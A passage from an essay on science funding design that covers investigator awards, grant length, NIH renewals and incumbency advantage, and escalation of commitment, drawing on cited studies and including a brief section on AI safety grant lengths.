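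According to FASEB, more than 70 percent of scientists with R01-type funding from NIGMS held a MIRA grant, a type of investigator award, by 2025. A public agency can therefore give investigator awards to ordinary laboratories as well as a small elite. The effect of the awards on research is less clear. Robinson-Hamm (2022), in *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council*, reported that established MIRA holders published significantly more papers per year than matched R01 holders. Among new investigators, the earliest groups of MIRA holders also published more than their R01 peers, but more recent groups, which had had less time to publish, did not. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants from the rest of NIH, which presumably left them more time for research.

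None of these measures shows whether MIRA holders explored more. Publishing more papers could even mean that they took fewer risks. Differences in funding again complicate the comparison, since NIGMS (2024) found that established investigators' median budgets were consistently higher under MIRA than under R01s.

Investigator awards can also attract political opposition. Canada's health research agency spent about $100 million of its $600 million annual budget on seven-year Foundation Grants, then decided to end them because the money had gone disproportionately to certain institutions and research areas and to one gender. Nintil found no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science.

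### The European Research Council

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund "high-risk/high-gain" research. Its grants average €2 million, last up to five years and let scientists choose their own topic and team. Applicants must still submit a proposal, and grantees must compete again for another grant. ERC grantees therefore have much of the freedom that HHMI investigators have, but not the lenient first renewal.

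Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013. They looked for papers that cited combinations of journals no earlier paper had cited together, and counted a paper as highly novel if its combinations were unusual enough to rank in the top 1 percent of its field. Such papers are more likely than others to become highly cited, but also more likely to attract hardly any citations, so they are a reasonable proxy for risky research.

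About 14 percent of applicants had published a highly novel paper in the previous five years. Their raw success rate was close to everyone else's, but people who publish more are more likely to have at least one novel paper. After Veugelers and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, applicants with a highly novel paper were less likely to succeed. For an otherwise typical applicant with a 10 percent chance of success, the estimate implies that having such a paper lowers the chance to about 7 percent. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants. It also applied to applicants with highly cited papers, though their chances were still well above average.

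The researchers then used difference-in-differences to examine whether winning a grant made people's work more novel. They found no significant effect for established scientists. Early-career winners became more likely to publish a highly novel paper, relative to applicants who lost at the final stage. But about three-fifths of this estimated effect came from the losers cutting back on novel work, so the competition itself may discourage exploration among those who lose. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that funders do not reward risk.

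The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), also reports a positive effect only for early-career winners. But the effect is fragile. In the 2022 analysis it disappeared when novelty was defined as the top 5 percent of papers instead of the top 1 percent. It was significant in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences, the field of the HHMI study. Winning a grant also had no detectable effect on a scientist's chance of publishing a paper in the top 1 percent by citations. The follow-up period was only five years, which may be too short for a new line of research to produce results. *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?* (Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz) also found that ERC funding did not increase novelty when winners were compared with equally excellent applicants who received no grant.

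The ERC results may differ from the HHMI results for at least two reasons. First, ERC winners get several years of freedom but no assurance about what will happen if they fail, and that assurance is essential in Manso's model. Fear of being denied renewal is reasonable, at least in the United States. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) found that NIH renewed riskier grants less often. Second, the ERC study may have removed more of the effect of selection, because it could compare winners with unsuccessful applicants for the same grant, a comparison group the HHMI study lacked.

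### HHMI's terms in 2026

HHMI lengthened the first term from five years to seven with the 19 investigators it appointed in 2018, who were each to receive about $8 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work* reports that a more recent group of 26 will each get roughly $11 million over seven years. HHMI's scientific leaders decide each renewal after a panel assesses the work. HHMI's current description of the programme does not mention the two-year phase-down.

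Applicants must have held their first independent faculty post for at least seven years, with no upper limit on career stage. The competition takes place every five years, according to UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions*, so unsuccessful applicants have a long wait before they can try again. Scientists now apply directly instead of being chosen by their universities, according to eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open* (2019). A repeat of the 2011 study on recent investigators would therefore have to account for the possibility that scientists who already wanted to explore were the most likely to apply.

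## How long a grant lasts

HHMI's awards differ from R01s in money, prestige and leniency as well as length. Length matters on its own because researchers must apply for their next grant before the current one ends. If applying, review and payment take a year, a three-year grant leaves two years to produce the results needed for renewal, and a seven-year grant leaves six. The longer grant lasts a little over twice as long but gives three times as much usable time. A researcher who spends the first year on an approach that fails has one year left to recover under the short grant and five under the long one.

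### The NIH calendar

A year is a fair estimate of how far ahead NIH grant holders must apply to renew. According to NIH's *Standard Due Dates*, scientists can apply to renew an R01 on 5 March, 5 July or 5 November, and the new funding starts six to nine months later at the earliest. The holder of a three-year grant that begins on 1 July 2026 must therefore apply by 5 November 2028 to avoid a gap in July 2029. But first applications often fail, and a researcher who wants time to revise and resubmit must first apply by 5 March 2028, only 20 months into the grant.

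| Length of grant | Last deadline that avoids a gap | Last deadline that leaves time for a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Month 28 | Month 20 |
| 5 years | Month 52 | Month 44 |
| 7 years | Month 76 | Month 68 |

(The last row is hypothetical, since NIH limits grants to five years at a time.)

Even these dates are optimistic. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, says in *Understand Standard Due Dates & Review Cycles* that applicants who succeed the first time typically wait 8 to 20 months between deadline and award. With a 20-month wait, the holder of a three-year grant would have to apply in month 16 to avoid a gap in funding.

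Short grants also mean more renewals, and Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH renews risky work less often. One of their measures of risk was how far scientists had moved from their own earlier research. If taking risks made each renewal a fifth less likely, a risk-taker on three-year grants would be only 26 percent as likely as a cautious colleague to win all six renewals needed over 21 years. On seven-year grants, which would need only two renewals, the risk-taker would be 64 percent as likely. The real difference could be larger, because a longer grant gives risky work more time to pay off before anyone judges it.

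Some people doubt that great discoveries need long grants. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* disputes the common claim that modern funders would have failed Max Planck, whose work began quantum theory. It argues that Planck took 20 years to come upon a problem that turned out to be extremely important, rather than spending 20 years on one problem, and that he could have told a review panel what he was doing at each stage.

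### What professors say they would do

The effect of a grant's length is hard to observe because longer grants are usually larger. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) covers 222,041 grants to about 150 US research institutions. Hardly any lasted more than six years, and each extra year came with about $500,000 more on average.

Myers and Tham ran a survey to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. They emailed 131,672 professors in all major fields, including the humanities, and about 3 percent completed it. The analysis covers 4,175 people, 59 percent of them with tenure. Myers and Tham asked each person to imagine receiving an unexpected grant to spend on any research they liked, and randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from 2 to 10 years. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow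 them to make.

The last two columns below apply the survey's estimates to lengthening a grant from three years to seven. The grant's total stays the same in the third column, so there is less money per year, and rises in proportion to its length in the fourth.

| Change | Share choosing it | Seven years, same total | Seven years, same money per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% | +1.5 points | +3.7 points |
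| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Work faster | 36% | −4.7 | −6.9 |
| Pursue less related projects | 33% | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.5 | +1.3 |

Across all professors in the survey, the fall in speed is the only statistically significant effect of grant length. But longer grants did make tenured professors more willing to take risks, though not professors without tenure. The effect of extending a grant from three years to seven differs by about 8 points between the two groups. Professors without tenure may face a decision about their jobs long before the grant runs out, in which case a few more years of research money don't protect them.

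Myers and Tham conclude that grant design has little effect on research strategy, because realistic changes of 15 to 30 percent in a grant's size or length shift researchers' choices by only 1 or 2 points. Extending a grant from three years to seven is a much bigger change, but the effects are still modest.

Larger grants led professors to expand existing projects and perhaps to pursue fewer new directions, though that decrease was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. These results make it a little less likely that money alone explains why HHMI investigators changed topics more than the prize winners did.

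In a second experiment, the professors compared a grant of 2 to 5 years with one of 6 to 10 years, and said how large the longer grant would have to be for them to value both equally. On average, they would give up about $57,000 of a $782,000 grant for one more year. They valued a 1 percent increase in a grant's size more than three times as much as a 1 percent increase in its length.

These professors had nothing at stake, and each interpreted "riskier" in their own way. Many may have ticked it because it sounds admirable, but that would raise the figure for every kind of grant. Because the lengths were random, it should not create a false difference between short and long grants. A more serious limitation is that people can't easily predict what they will do in the second year of a failing project with a renewal deadline approaching. The survey also left out what would happen when the grant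 ended, which determines whether exploration is safe or dangerous in Manso's model.

The low value that professors placed on extra time should also be interpreted cautiously. An extra year in this survey only gave them longer to spend the same amount of money. HHMI's longer terms cover additional years of salary and laboratory costs, which is worth far more.

Grant length may have a bigger influence on who applies. Myers and Tham found that people who dislike risk care more about a grant's length, relative to its amount, than others do. A funder that offers long, small grants to encourage bold work could therefore attract unusually cautious applicants.

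### Fewer openings each year

A funder with $100 million a year can support 200 laboratories at $500,000 each, however long the grants last. With four-year grants, 50 places open each year, and with seven-year grants, about 29. If 400 outside laboratories apply each year, along with those whose grants are ending, and all have equal chances, 11 percent of applicants succeed with four-year grants and 7 percent with seven-year grants. Longer terms make exploration safer for people who already have a grant, but the funder tries fewer new people, and each poor choice takes up a place for longer.

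Having fewer grants to award may also make selection more cautious. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, ran two experiments with scientists who had held NIH grants. In one, 313 scientists ranked proposals with randomly assigned review scores. They cared mostly about the average score, but for a given average they slightly preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed. In the other, 250 scientists chose four proposals out of ten and then learned that they could fund only three. The proposals they dropped tended to have lower average scores and more disagreement among reviewers than those they kept. When the budget instead grew to five, they showed no particular preference for adding a proposal on which reviewers disagreed.

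Carson and colleagues did not vary the length of grants, so their result applies here only if longer commitments leave fewer places to fill. Disagreement among reviewers is also an imperfect sign of risk, since they can disagree about a proposal that is merely confusing.

A funder can lengthen grants without funding fewer scientists by making each grant smaller. NIGMS did this with MIRA. According to AAMC, the association of US medical schools, early grantees received about 12 percent less on average than before, and the savings went to additional investigators. Myers and Tham estimate that MIRA grants were about 30 percent longer than the usual ones. By their figures, an average professor would give up about 8 percent of a grant for that much extra time, so the trade was slightly unattractive unless the scientist also valued MIRA's flexibility.

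### NIH's up-front payments

NIH normally pays for a four-year grant one year at a time, from each year's budget. In 2025 it began paying many more grants in full at the start. Jeremy Berg explains in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that each four-year grant paid this way takes the place of three others that could have started in the same year.

Suppose NIH has $100 million for new four-year grants that cost $500,000 a year. If it pays annually, it can start 200 grants. If it reserves half the money for up-front payment, it can start 100 grants paid annually and 25 paid up front at $2 million each, or 125 in total. The drop in new grants is temporary, because the 25 grants paid up front take no money from later budgets. NIH defended the change on this basis, saying it would free more money for new projects in future years.

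Researchers gain little in return, because their grants last no longer than before and, as Berg notes, NIH already approved 98 to 99 percent of the annual payments. The policy therefore shows what it costs a funder to commit money early, but it provides almost no evidence about how longer grants affect research.

NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that the success rate for research project grants fell from 21.3 percent in 2023 to 18.5 percent in 2024 and 13.0 percent in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of new and renewed grants fell by 20.5 percent, while applications rose by 12.9 percent. If applications had stayed at their 2024 level, the 2025 success rate would have been 14.7 percent, so the fall in awards accounts for roughly two-thirds of that year's drop. NIH attributes the fall in awards only partly to up-front funding. AONL's *NIH research funding grant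 success rates fall in 2025* reports that success rates per scientist, which are higher because many people submit several applications, fell by seven percentage points for both early-career and established R01 applicants.

The drop threatened work that some scientists already had under way. Joshua Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University, had a proposal whose score he thought would surely have won funding in earlier years. He told The Transmitter that he didn't know whether to close existing projects or put more effort into new applications.

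NIH had planned to spend half of its 2026 money for competing project grants on up-front awards, but Congress capped the amount at the 2025 level. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) estimates that NIH paid 10 percent of competing project grants up front in 2024, 25 percent in 2025 and 22 percent in 2026. Competitive awards of all kinds recovered to within 2 percent of their 2024 total. Some recovery was to be expected because the grants paid in full in 2025 needed no money from the 2026 budget. NIH (2026) announced in October that it had funded a record 1,648 early-stage investigators and planned to make more investigator awards. As of November, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget or its conditions, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

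### Grant lengths in AI safety

In AI safety, the people with the least job security tend to get the shortest grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations, has often paid independent researchers for six months or a year at a time. In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for projects lasting 6 to 24 months and also offered support for whole organisations. Longer grants go mostly to universities. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley about $11 million over five years.

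Lead times matter even more for grants this short. If a funder takes three months to decide, a researcher on a one-year grant has nine months of work to show when applying for the next one, and a researcher on a six-month grant has three. Three months may be enough to apply a familiar technique to a new model and write it up, but probably not to find out why a method that works on small networks fails on large ones.

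The main argument for short grants is that AI changes quickly. A five-year plan written in 2021 predates ChatGPT, and a new generation of models can make a research question irrelevant within months. Funders also know little about newcomers to a young field. With $300,000, a funder could support one researcher for three years or three researchers for one year each, and it would learn more about whom to back next by choosing the second.

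Rapid change is a better argument against fixed plans than against long support, because the holder of an investigator award can drop an obsolete question immediately. A funder could guarantee salaries for three years and leave the research plan open. It could make shorter commitments for expensive items such as compute, which AI companies may reassign every quarter.

The clearest finding about grant length in Myers and Tham's survey was that shorter grants made professors put more weight on speed, which supports the worry that short grants encourage quick papers. Speed is sometimes valuable, because a safety result may be of little use if it arrives after companies have deployed the system it concerns. But short grants may also lead researchers to choose questions because they can answer them before the next application. Grant length probably matters more for independent researchers, whose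 salaries end with the grant, than for the professors in the survey.

Some people in the field argue that security makes people complacent, and point to tenured professors and government employees. Ederer and Manso's lemonade experiment somewhat supports this, since subjects on a fixed wage explored less carefully than those whose later results affected their pay. That is a reason to review the work seriously at the end of a long grant, but not to shorten the grant. A one-year grant makes sense as a trial for someone the funder doesn't know. If the year goes well and the question is hard, the next grant should be longer.

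## Grant renewals and the advantage of incumbents

R01 holders who need more money when their grant ends apply for competing renewals, which succeed about twice as often as new applications. Part of this gap is deserved, because people who have already won a grant tend to have better projects and a working laboratory. The rest may be incumbency advantage, the extra chance of funding that comes from already holding a grant.

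### From progress report to decision

A cell biologist with a five-year R01 must apply for renewal in the fourth year. The application describes progress so far and plans for the next few years. Reviewers judge progress largely by the papers that acknowledge the grant, which favours work that finishes on time. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that 21 percent of papers crediting an R01 came out more than a year after its funding ended, usually too late to influence the renewal.

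The teaching case *Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health* (Azoulay, 2015) describes how NIH reviewed grant applications at the time. NIH sent each application to a study section, a committee of scientists from related fields. Three members scored the project's significance, approach and novelty, the team, and its laboratory. The full committee discussed roughly the top half of the applications, and every member scored each one discussed. NIH averaged these scores and converted them into percentile ranks so that a committee could not favour its own field by scoring generously. Each institute then funded applications in order of rank until its money ran out. If that happened at the 15th percentile, a renewal application at the 14th would be funded for another term, while one at the 16th would have to be revised and resubmitted as the old grant ran down. NIH has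 since changed parts of this process, and in November 2025 it announced a common strategy for funding decisions across its institutes.

The biologist has some real advantages over a newcomer. An existing grant can pay for the preliminary data that reviewers want, while a newcomer must fund them some other way. The biologist also has working equipment and trained staff. If a newcomer needs a year to hire and train a team, a five-year grant buys four years of research from the newcomer and five from the established laboratory. The newcomer's work would have to be 25 percent more valuable per year to produce the same total value. A funder who cared only about future results would therefore renew some projects that it would not start today, much as Dixit's firms stay in markets they would no longer enter.

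### Capecchi's gamble

These advantages shrink when a researcher changes direction. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi, at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on his previous research. The third was gene targeting, a way to alter a chosen gene in a mammal's cells, and they thought DNA introduced into a cell had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. According to Azoulay, NIH awarded the grant but strongly recommended that Capecchi drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it instead.

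Capecchi later called this "a big gamble", because NIH would have ended his funding if he had not produced strong data in time. He had the data within four years. The reviewers of his 1984 renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques used to make knockout mice, in which scientists have disabled a chosen gene.

NIH let Capecchi spend the money against its advice, so the pressure to play safe came from the need to renew the grant. But his success doesn't show that the rule was bad. If 20 scientists had each ignored their reviewers' advice to pursue an idea with a 5 percent chance of success, on average one would have succeeded and 19 would have lost their grants and gone unnoticed. The reviewers could therefore have judged the odds correctly even though Capecchi succeeded. His story also doesn't show how many scientists took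 similar advice and gave up a good idea.

### How often renewals succeed

In 2015 NIH funded 34.5 percent of applications to renew R01-type grants and 16.1 percent of applications for new ones, according to figures that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite. Renewal was easier in earlier decades. Of the grants they followed between 1980 and 2015, 45.2 percent won renewal, compared with 35.9 percent of those up for renewal in 2015. These shares include grants whose holders never applied for renewal. Grants that had already been renewed at least once won renewal 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.4 percent for grants up for their first renewal.

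R01s have generally become harder to win. The overall success rate, which combines new applications and renewals, fell from 32 percent in 2001 to 17 percent in 2013, according to NCSES, the US government's science statistics office. It rose to 21.6 percent by 2023, according to NIH, then dropped to 13.0 percent in 2025. NIH's 2025 summary does not separate renewals from new applications. If renewals were still a little over twice as likely to succeed, the rates would have been about 11 or 12 percent for new applications and 25 percent for renewals.

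Much of this gap could exist even if reviewers ignored who already had a grant. Suppose 1,000 scientists apply for their first grant. Two hundred are excellent and have a 40 percent chance of success, while the other 800 have a 10 percent chance. Eighty from each group win, for an overall success rate of 16 percent. If all 160 winners apply for renewal with the same individual chances, 25 percent will succeed, because half of them are excellent, compared with a fifth of the original applicants. If half of the less able winners have had poor results and don't apply, the rate rises to 30 percent.

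Reviewers also respond to the work itself. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that renewed grants had produced an average of 8.1 papers, against 7.0 for the others, and that those papers eventually received over 50 percent more citations. Success rates alone can't show how much of an incumbent's advantage remains after accounting for better work and for who chooses to apply. Some of the advantage may come from reviewers' trust in a familiar name or a funder's attachment to its past choices.

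### Just above and just below the line

One way to separate the effect of winning a grant from the effect of ability is to compare applicants who barely won with those who barely lost. If a committee ranks 100 applicants and can fund 20, the 20th and 21st are probably about equally good, and a different committee might have swapped them, but only the 20th gets a grant. Over many competitions, differences in ability between such applicants should roughly cancel out, so any large difference in their later careers probably comes from winning. The result applies only to applicants near the cut-off, and may not hold for outstanding or hopeless ones.

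Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied Dutch grants for recent PhDs in *The Matthew effect in science funding*. The Matthew effect is the tendency for early success to bring more success. The early-career grant was worth €250,000, and scientists could later compete for a mid-career grant of up to €800,000. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each early-career competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

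| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Became a full professor | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in further grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cut-off. The extra funding therefore doesn't seem to have been a reward for better research made possible by the first grant.

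Many losers stopped applying, although they were no more likely than winners to have left academia or the country. Among applicants for the mid-career grant, 44 percent of the winners succeeded (26 / 59), compared with 25 percent of the losers (10 / 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25 percent of the time, about 15 percent of all losers would have won the grant instead of 10 percent, so the difference in applications would explain about a third of the gap between the two groups. It would explain about half if the additional applicants had done as well as the winners.

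The remaining gap might exist because the earlier award impressed reviewers, or because it gave winners the time and resources to write a better proposal. Bol's team could not separate these explanations.

A study of NIH applicants seems to point the other way. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who applied for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005, 561 who narrowly won and 623 who narrowly missed. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. One near miss led to a 12.6 percent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years. But the losers who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and a larger share of their papers ranked in the top 5 percent by citations for their field and year (16.1 percent versus 13.3 percent in the first five years).

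Wang and colleagues suggest that rejection may have taught something to the applicants who stayed in research, or made them try harder. To test whether it had instead driven out the weaker scientists, they removed enough of the least successful winners to make the dropout rates equal. The rejected applicants still outperformed the remaining winners.

This test does not fully rule out selection, because the dropouts in the two groups may have differed in hit rate as well as number. Suppose each group has 100 scientists who publish equally often. For half of them, 20 percent of papers are hits, and for the other half, 8 percent. If 20 winners leave at random, the remaining winners still average 14 percent. If 31 losers leave, all from the weaker half, the remaining losers average 16.7 percent. Removing 11 more winners from the weaker half makes the groups equal in size but raises the winners'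 average to only 15 percent. The losers would appear to have improved even though rejection had no effect on their work.

Some evidence goes against this explanation. The remaining winners and losers had similar records before the decision, and the result also held when the study included everyone still publishing. But scientists may have decided whether to carry on based on how their work went after the rejection, which their earlier records could not show.

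The Dutch and American findings are compatible, because Bol's team measured funding for everyone, including people who gave up, while Wang's team measured the quality of papers by people who stayed. In both countries, narrow losers were less likely to seek further funding. Neither study found that they did worse research than the winners. Incumbency advantage would produce this pattern of a funding gap without a matching gap in the quality of work. Both studies measured how a first grant affects a later career, but they didn't measure how much an existing grant helps its holder renew the same project, where a trained team and familiar reviewers might matter more.

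### When the money arrives late

Even a laboratory that wins its renewal may have to wait for the money. More than 20 percent of successful renewals between 2005 and 2018 began over 30 days after the old grant ended, according to the Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*.

Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, used spending records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose R01 grants were renewed late with others whose renewals arrived on time. Late-renewed laboratories with only one R01 cut their spending by about half between three months before the grant expired and a year after, and by more than 90 percent in the worst month. Most of the reduction was in payments to staff. Their spending caught up with that of the on-time laboratories about nine months after expiry. Late-renewed laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending steady,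 but they also employed somewhat fewer people. The estimates for publications were too imprecise to show whether research output fell.

Funding interruptions are not random, since NIH may fund its preferred projects first. That could distort a comparison of publications, but it less convincingly explains why payroll falls suddenly and begins to recover when the money arrives.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked university spending to tax and census records. They found that in laboratories with a single R01, an interruption in funding made staff 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, more likely to stop working in the United States. About half of those who stopped working there appear to have left the country permanently. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than colleagues whose funding had continued, and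 trainees and other junior staff had the largest losses.

A delay in renewing a grant can destroy some of the continuity that makes renewal worthwhile. Delays also give laboratories a reason to hold several grants as insurance. NIH (2026) classes investigators as "at-risk" if their funding will run out next year without a new award. These investigators have a strong reason to propose safe projects.

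Delays may have been worse than usual in 2025. According to the AAMC, NIH had committed $1.6 billion to new and renewed grants by the end of April, compared with $2.3 billion a year earlier.

### Does renewal keep researchers on the same topic?

A scientist who changes topic gives up much of the incumbent's advantage. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured such changes using the keywords that the National Library of Medicine assigns to papers. They counted the pairs of keywords in a grant's papers that had not appeared together in the scientist's work during the previous five years. Grants in the top tenth for new pairs were renewed at a rate 6.9 percentage points lower than those in the bottom tenth, after adjusting for differences between the scientists and their institutions. The difference was similar when the original proposal had already departed from the scientist's earlier work, so NIH sometimes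 approved a change of direction and then declined to renew the grant.

For most measures of risk, the penalty was larger for scientists in their first R01 term, whereas HHMI was most lenient at the first renewal. Members of the National Academy of Sciences seemed to face a smaller penalty, but there were too few of them to estimate it precisely.

Some of this penalty may be justified, because people who enter an unfamiliar field may do worse work there. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect the penalty is too large, partly because patents cited later papers from riskier renewed grants more often. But this is an average for the risky grants that NIH renewed. Whether NIH should renew more risky grants depends on those that narrowly missed renewal, which could be much less promising.

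Scientists can stay on a topic while taking up new ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that grants were more likely to be renewed if their papers used keyword combinations that had only recently entered the literature. A laboratory can satisfy reviewers by applying a new technique to its usual subject, but even a well-established idea can be risky for a scientist who has never worked on it.

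Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, found that published papers that built on newer ideas were more likely to have NIH funding, but that papers using very recent ideas had it less often than papers whose ideas had had time to mature. Their earlier working paper, *Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2018), found that NIH had become less likely over several decades to fund work based on the most recent advances. It attributed much of the overall preference for newer ideas to NIH's preference for basic science over clinical research. Bhattacharya became NIH's director in 2025.

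Renewals could contribute to this delay by keeping money with established programmes, but Packalen and Bhattacharya didn't establish that, because they looked at whether papers had NIH funding, not whether the funding came from a renewal. New applicants also need time to gather preliminary data and get through review, which would delay support for recent ideas even if NIH abolished renewals.

Losing a grant doesn't seem to make scientists explore more. Wang and colleagues compared the keywords in scientists' papers from before and after a funding decision, and found little evidence that those who narrowly missed a grant changed direction more than those who narrowly won one. The losers were also no more likely to publish highly novel papers. The study found only weak evidence that they moved towards popular topics. Scientists may keep to familiar subjects mainly because of their training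 and interests. If so, changing the renewal rules would have less effect than critics of the current rules hope.

No study seems to have directly measured how far renewed projects drift from their original aims. The closest evidence comes from Azoulay and Greenblatt's data, in which 73 percent of the keyword pairs in papers from renewed grants were new to the scientist, compared with 74 percent for grants that ended. This measure is very sensitive to small changes in keywords. A paper with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, and replacing three of the keywords changes 30 of them, or 45 percent. A laboratory could therefore produce mostly new pairs while studying the same protein for 20 years.

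## Why funders keep supporting failing projects

People who chose a project often have reasons to keep funding it after evidence suggests it is failing. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more resources into a failing course of action because of what was already invested or promised. Officials may want to justify an earlier choice or protect their reputation, or they may be under pressure from partners and politicians. Even a funder that reasons perfectly can keep supporting a failing project if it cannot credibly refuse more money, a problem known as the soft budget constraint.

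### Defending an earlier choice

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 students to play the finance chief of a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development. The rest learned that another executive had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or sunk further and the other had done the opposite. They then split $20 million between the two divisions.

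Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division more money when it had done badly ($13.0 million) than when it had done well ($9.2 million). This finding became the classic evidence for escalation, but attempts to reproduce it have had mixed results. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) tested seven versions of the experiment about advertising and product design. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiment with 400 people.

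| Who made the first choice | Share reinvested after bad results | Share reinvested after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The participant (Staw) | 65% | 46% |
| The participant (Armstrong and colleagues, average of seven versions) | 54% | 55% |
| The participant (Dhanda and colleagues) | 42% | 57% |
| Someone else (Dhanda and colleagues) | 35% | 45% |

In the 2025 replication, people who had made the first choice gave their division $1.4 million more after bad results than people who had inherited it. They also gave it $2.5 million more after good results, so they seem to have favoured their own choice whatever the results, rather than tried especially hard to rescue it. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people who had not made the first choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers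 (Economics and Business Review, 2021) found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers.

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's students couldn't tell which division would earn more in future, so neither choice was clearly a mistake. The money was imaginary too, and *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments on responsibility have had real consequences. Pooling 98 estimates from the wider sunk-cost literature does show an effect, although its size depends on the kind of decision.

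UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* describes some evidence from real companies in Guenzel's study of takeovers. When a buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, a rise in its share price before completion makes the deal more expensive in dollars, even if the business it is buying has not improved. Buyers whose costs rose in this way later sold the business at a rate 8 to 9 percent lower. Guenzel did not find this effect in deals that fixed the dollar price. Sunk costs therefore seem to have a modest influence on experienced managers.

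### Reputation and careers

Officials may also keep a project going because stopping it would make the failure visible. In *Credit and Punishment*, Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017) followed nearly 1,500 corporate bankers from 1994 to 2014 and found that the bankers were more likely to leave their bank after a borrower defaulted, went bankrupt or had its credit rating lowered. A grant officer who fears something similar has a reason to give a failing project another year. The funder pays for that year, and the officer may have moved to another job before it ends.

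People may admire an officer who keeps funding a failing project. In experiments with 2,754 US adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who put in more money after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, observers preferred people who declined to invest.

If responsibility or reputation makes people hide failures, a new manager should be quicker to admit them. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) tested this with nine years of data from 132 California banks. Turnover among senior executives predicted larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which makes it less likely that the banks had dismissed executives for admitting bad loans.

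But new managers have their own reasons to write off loans. They can blame the losses on their predecessors, and later results will look better by comparison. The study therefore shows that a change of manager affects how many failures a bank admits, but not whether the old manager admitted too few or the new one too many.

The pressure to continue is strongest when a manager has no other project. In 2004 the economists Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Small companies that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from phase 1 trials to phase 2. The small companies' candidates then had weaker results in phase 2 and were less likely to reach phase 3 or win approval.

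The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves, which suggests that managers were spending shareholders' money to keep developing their only viable drug rather than taking sensible gambles. Established companies had other candidates to turn to. Similarly, a research institute with one agenda, or a grant officer with one flagship project, has more to lose by stopping than someone who oversees ten projects.

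### Pressure from partners

In *Throwing good money after bad*, Guler (2007) studied US venture capital investments between 1989 and 2004 and found that firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though expected returns were falling. This is surprising because venture capitalists have experience, competitors and a share of the profits, and they usually invest in rounds, which gives them regular opportunities to stop.

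Guler also studied the investment process directly, and attributes part of the problem to internal politics and to pressure from co-investors and limited partners (the institutions and individuals whose money the firm invests). These pressures can keep a company funded even if none of the people involved believes in it. A partner who votes to end a colleague's favourite investment may need that colleague's vote next month. If the firm stops funding a company, co-investors may resent having to fill the gap and could leave the firm out of their next deal.

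Research funders have similar relationships. A foundation that shares the cost of a programme with a government agency can't leave without affecting the agency's budget and perhaps hurting its own chances of working with the agency again. Adding partners doesn't always make a decision more independent. Guler suggests that safeguards against one person's bias, such as group decisions, can create these political pressures.

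### The soft budget constraint

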